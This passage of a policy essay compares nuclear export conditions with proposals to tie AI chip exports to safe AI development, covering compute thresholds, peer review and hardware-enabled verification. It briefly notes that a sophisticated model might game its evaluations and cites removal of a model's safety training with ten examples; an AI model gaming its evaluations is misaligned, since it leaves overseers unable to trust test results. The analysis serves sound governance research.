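4. So chip suppliers may make exports depend on safe development.

### Testing the argument

Nuclear suppliers regulate how recipients guard their sites, but American regulators refused to regulate how they keep their reactors safe. In May 1980 the NRC authorized Westinghouse to export a reactor to the Philippines. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981), opponents argued that the commission should have examined the effects on the Philippine environment and on 32,000 American military personnel in the area. A federal appeals court upheld the licence in March 1981. One judge, in an opinion no colleague joined, stressed the foreign-policy problems that arise when one country's regulator assesses impacts in another.

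The NRC told a hearing in 1980 that it preferred to help other countries through cooperative programs and did not want a "domestic-style health and safety review" in export licensing. Its staff also could not make full use of their safety expertise abroad unless the host country gave them information. Physical security was already a licensing criterion, so the commission had to consider whether the Philippines would guard the reactor adequately, but it did not have to consider whether people living nearby would be safe.

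The commission did consider whether the exports to the Philippines could harm US territory or the global commons (areas such as the high seas that belong to no country). It concluded that the risks were acceptable, according to the court's opinion on Justia. This supports the idea that cross-border harm gives a supplier a reason to look at safety. But a single review before shipment is much less than setting continuing terms for how the recipient runs the reactor. Governments have also long accepted that reactor accidents can cross borders, yet they have still left reactor safety mainly to the country where the reactor stands.

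AI could do such harm more easily than a reactor in one respect, because fallout weakens with distance, whereas anyone in the world could use a dangerous model once its developer had put it online. One possible route is through attacks on nuclear sites. The experts consulted for *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) thought that leading models could help attackers choose and plan these attacks, for example by combining licensing documents, environmental assessments and satellite images to infer a plant's layout. Some questioned how much the newest models add, and the attackers would probably still have to get inside the site.

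Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that experts also disagree about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. The argument needs only the claim that unsafe AI could do serious harm abroad, which is hard to deny. But it does not cover everything called AI safety. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that states disagree about bias and misinformation, which are not clearly matters of international security. A supplier that justified its conditions by cross-border harm would have to limit them to dangers such as loss of control and help with weapons.

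The conclusion that safety conditions are legitimate can mean two things. It can mean that suppliers may set them, which hardly needs arguing, since a supplier is free to refuse a sale and the nuclear guidelines let each supplier add conditions of its own. It can also mean that recipients ought to accept the conditions as fair. The danger alone does not establish this, because fairness also depends on how much of a burden the conditions impose, who wrote the standard and whether anyone can tell if a recipient has met it.

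### What a safety condition costs the recipient

Theft harms the recipient, so a security condition mostly requires what the recipient already wants. A safety condition may require a sacrifice, since a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a rival, and one that holds back a dangerous model loses the income from it.

Aarne and Petrie give the example of supervising AI systems as they work. Every developer would probably want to supervise its systems adequately, but might interrupt them less often, or use less computing power to watch them, to gain an advantage. Suppose a condition requires developers to use 10 percent of their computing power for supervision. A developer that secretly uses 2 percent has 98 percent left for other work instead of 90, about 9 percent more than an honest competitor with the same chips. A data center that secretly dismisses its guards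 also saves money, but it exposes its own chips to thieves.

The difference in incentives between nuclear security and AI safety is partly one of degree. AI developers do not want models that deceive their customers, and a government that agrees its nuclear sites need guards may still put off paying for them. But the difference affects how much checking a condition needs. The American teams that visited nuclear sites mostly looked for neglect, on dates the host had agreed to. A supplier checking AI safety would also have to look for concealment, because the recipient has something to gain by cheating.

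An AI safety condition would therefore resemble physical protection in what it regulates, but it would need a right of entry like the one safeguards inspectors have. Nuclear suppliers never obtained that right for physical protection, even though their recipients had less reason to cheat than AI recipients would.

### Disagreement about what is safe

The nuclear suppliers agreed on levels of protection before asking recipients to accept them, but chip suppliers have no agreed standard of safe development to ask recipients to meet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists five places that dominate the supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), and so few suppliers might seem easy to bring together.

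The rules in the Netherlands and the United States already differ. EU law, which applies in the Netherlands, treats a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Suppliers would also have to agree on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. If a recipient has no convincing test results either way, it could go ahead under Righetti's approach but not under Miotti and Wasil's.

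The tests are a further problem. A visiting official can see a fence, but evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are still an immature science. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. Even clear results can be hard to interpret. A model that does badly on questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a model as safe.

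Nuclear security has a similar problem, but a state can at least test its guards with mock attacks based on its description of likely attackers. AI developers have no comparable description of everything that could go wrong. A sophisticated model might also try to game its evaluations, as Aarne and Petrie mention, whereas uranium's enrichment does not change in response to an inspection.

### How governments handle reactor safety

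The nuclear guidelines contain one clear safety condition, the commitment to IAEA safety standards, but it applies only to enrichment and reprocessing. The same clause requires the recipient to adhere to accepted safety conventions. The best known of these, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, so a country could comply with it fully and still run an unsafe enrichment plant.

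Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It sets out principles and leaves the detailed standards to voluntary IAEA guidance. Each party must, for example, keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and assess a plant's safety before construction and throughout its life. If a party cannot upgrade an unsafe plant, it should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, though it may consider the economic impact when setting the date. Countries near a proposed plant can ask for information to judge the likely effect on their territory, but they have no veto.

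The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and parties resolve disagreements by consulting each other. It relies on peer review, in which each party reports at least every three years on how it has met its obligations. The other parties send written questions about the report and discuss it in a confidential meeting.

The latest review, in April 2026, shows how much work this involves and how uneven participation is. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 87 of the 98 parties attended. Parties submitted 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79. Thirteen parties filed no report, another eleven (including China) filed late, and 33 asked no questions. The thirteen have no nuclear power plants, so their missing reports matter less. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received.

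A government can also take full part in peer review and still misreport its compliance. Japan stated in its 2010 report that it had "ensured implementation" of the convention. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, concluded that Japan had apparently not met the convention's provisions on independent regulation and safe siting. He thinks peer review may well have raised standards, but says nobody can really measure its success.

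After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. The United States, China and India rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Switzerland then proposed an amendment with specific safety targets for new and existing reactors. Countries with older reactors, including the United States, objected that upgrades would be too expensive or impossible, and that they would have to close plants.

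Manufacturers lobbied too, because a detailed standard could favor one design over another. The American AP1000 reactor is designed to hold a molten core inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR is designed to catch it in a structure outside. Each maker wanted the standard to accept its own solution. A standard for AI safety tests could cause similar disputes, since it might suit one developer's methods better than another's.

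In February 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead because, according to the IAEA, they could not agree on the Swiss proposal. The Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, said that countries that already met the proposed standard or had no reactors would have agreed to the amendment. Without the major nuclear powers, though, it would not have achieved its purpose.

This is a discouraging precedent for binding AI safety conditions. Reactor operators have strong reasons to avoid a meltdown, yet governments still refused binding targets that would have made them close or rebuild their own plants. A chip supplier could more realistically require recipients to join a peer review. It could easily check whether a company had filed a report and answered questions, but Japan's report shows that this would establish little about the company's safety.

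### An operating limit for AI

A more promising nuclear model is the rule that a supplied enrichment plant should not produce uranium enriched above 20 percent. An inspector can check this by measuring enrichment, without judging whether the recipient runs its plant wisely. The limit still allows ordinary power-reactor fuel, which is enriched to 5 percent or less.

An AI equivalent might be a promise by the recipient not to exceed a set amount of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, in a single training run without the supplier's consent. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, so the limit would cover many of the models most likely to be dangerous. But it isn't obvious where to set the limit. Among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Wasil want rules to apply from 10²¹ calculations, Trager and colleagues from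 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI from 10²⁵.

The table shows how long training runs of these sizes would take on Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit calculations a second, and training is assumed to reach 40 percent of that speed.

| Training compute | Who uses or proposes the threshold | Time on 1,000 H200s | Time on 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 42 minutes | 25 seconds |
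| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU law | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | The 2023 US order | 8 years | 29 days |

With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a supplier could rely almost entirely on counting chips at a small site, because 1,000 chips would need most of a year to exceed the limit. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed it in three days, between inspections, so the supplier would need a reliable record of how the chips had been used.

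Under the limit, the owner of a data center that only runs finished models for customers would give up little, much as a power company gives up little by doing without highly enriched uranium. A company that bought chips to train a leading model of its own could not use them for that purpose. Civil reactor fuel and weapons material differ greatly in enrichment, but a single large training run can produce a model that is both commercially valuable and dangerous.

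A compute limit would also need frequent revision, whereas the physics of uranium stays the same. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability. If, for example, the requirement halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations today would need about an eighth of that in three years, and the limit would have to fall in proportion to keep covering it. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. A company planning a data center would have trouble accepting a limit that could drop several times before the building was finished.

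Some dangerous changes to a model need so little compute that no plausible limit on training runs would catch them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

The nuclear suppliers also try to design enrichment plants so that they cannot enrich uranium beyond 20 percent. Chip makers could do something similar by selling chips in fixed sets with slow connections outside the set, an option that rebuilding.tech mentions. This would hamper large training runs but leave the chips useful for running finished models.

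### Proposals that link chips to safe development

The conditional export controls that rebuilding.tech proposes would reward manufacturers for building in such features. Buyers in less trusted countries could import 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence, or the diffusion rule's full 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Now that the rule is gone, the proposal would need a new legal basis. It is also closer to a security measure than a safety one, because a tamper-resistant chip that reports its location could qualify without the buyer having to test any models.

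Belfield's proposal comes much closer to a safety condition. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states would have to make verifiable commitments to safe and secure practices. They could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency found them compliant. Their own laws might eventually require companies to assess risks before a large training run, open data centers to audits and obtain approval before releasing a high-risk model. A state that did not comply would lose access to new chips until it did.

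Belfield would build this in stages, starting with a chip registry, then adding audits and hardware security features. States would have to meet the safety terms only in the final stage. This order is sensible, since a supplier that does not know where its chips are cannot withhold them effectively. Belfield acknowledges that the idea would be much less effective if developers learned to train leading models with far less computing power.

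The nuclear comparison is weaker than Belfield suggests. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports depend on IAEA safeguards. Safeguards inspectors only account for nuclear material. They don't judge how well a site guards it or how safely the site runs, although Belfield describes the IAEA as monitoring whether nuclear plants are safe and secure. The agency he proposes would have the access of a safeguards inspectorate and use it to judge safety. Governments have never accepted that combination for nuclear power.

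Aarne and Petrie propose getting much of the evidence from the chips themselves. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to record and prove how its owner had used it. A developer could show how much compute a training run used and which evaluations it ran, at what stage and with what results. It could also prove that it had stayed within a limit without revealing details of its model. This would supply the records needed to check compliance with a compute limit at a large site.

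The hardware could not make anyone comply, though. Aarne and Petrie say that recipients would verify their conduct only under some outside threat, such as an end to chip sales. Evidence from one data center also could not rule out secret work in another that used ordinary chips. Recipients would also have to trust that the design had no hidden back doors, and Aarne and Petrie suggest an open international review, or even duplicate processors from rival blocs, to guard against them.

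They also propose a simpler safety rule, which would require a developer to use a set amount of computing power to supervise each model it deploys, by whatever method it chose. A supplier could check this amount, as it could the 20 percent limit. But the rule would measure effort, so a developer could meet it with supervision that did not work.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes that chips attest to training compute and to the completion of safety evaluations before release. Unusual patterns of use or missing reports would lead to closer scrutiny. A recipient that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem, would then lose its certification, and in serious cases would face export controls. These steps would give the supplier milder options than cutting off all chips, which it might never do. The weakness is that a log can show that a developer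 completed an evaluation, but not whether the evaluation was any good.

### Objections and replies

A supplier that sets safety conditions abroad will face questions about its own companies. Gomes cites figures from 2025 showing that about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Conditions on recipients elsewhere would therefore have covered only about a tenth. If unsafe development threatens everyone, regulating that tenth while leaving the American share alone makes little sense.

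Belfield proposes regulating at home first and then asking other countries to match those rules. That would be fairer, and companies in the supplier country would have less reason to fear competition from a "compute haven" with looser rules. But under this approach a government can't use export conditions as a substitute for a domestic law it has failed to pass. The American refusal to accept new targets for old reactors suggests that costly safety rules are hard to agree on once an industry is already running.

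Recipients could also buy chips elsewhere. Safety conditions would probably drive away more buyers than security conditions, because they cost more to meet and offer the buyer less in return. Buyers that wanted to skip the tests would be the most likely to leave, so the conditions could end up binding mainly careful companies. Gomes makes a related argument that restrictions on open models can push users toward smugglers and providers that nobody oversees.

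Belfield replies that a buyer that leaves would lose access to the best chips. That loss is a strong deterrent only while the alternatives are clearly worse. A supplier can ask more of buyers when its lead is large. As rivals catch up, it has to drop conditions, starting with the most burdensome.

Conditions may also serve commercial ends. In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the Chinese scholars Yao Xu and Li Chenyao describe American chip policy as a way to turn a technological lead into political power and economic rents. Their main evidence is the draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. For projects with more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the rule would reportedly have required security assurances from the host government and "matching investment" in American AI, which would have done nothing for security.

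Yao and Li also object to inspections. They think that letting American officials enter a foreign data center and read its logs would threaten the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security, and would make the site something like a US "enclave". They expect such demands to split AI development into a camp centered on the United States and another that has to develop on its own.

China is the main target of American chip controls, so its scholars have an interest in discouraging other countries from accepting them. But their complaint resembles Brazil's objection to nuclear conditions and the American objection to compulsory reactor standards. Belfield also expects big importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access. The complaint would be stronger against safety conditions, because an inspector judging how a company trains its models must see more of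 its secrets than one checking its physical security.

Proofs from the hardware could address part of this, because a recipient could show that it had kept to a limit without opening its files. A supplier could also publish its terms, apply them to every buyer and keep investment and other favors out of them. Gomes would go further and require several parties to approve any decision to slow down or disable chips, with public logs and rules that expire unless renewed. He also wants regional bodies such as the African Union and Mercosur to check compliance, so that poorer countries would help run the system they are subject to.
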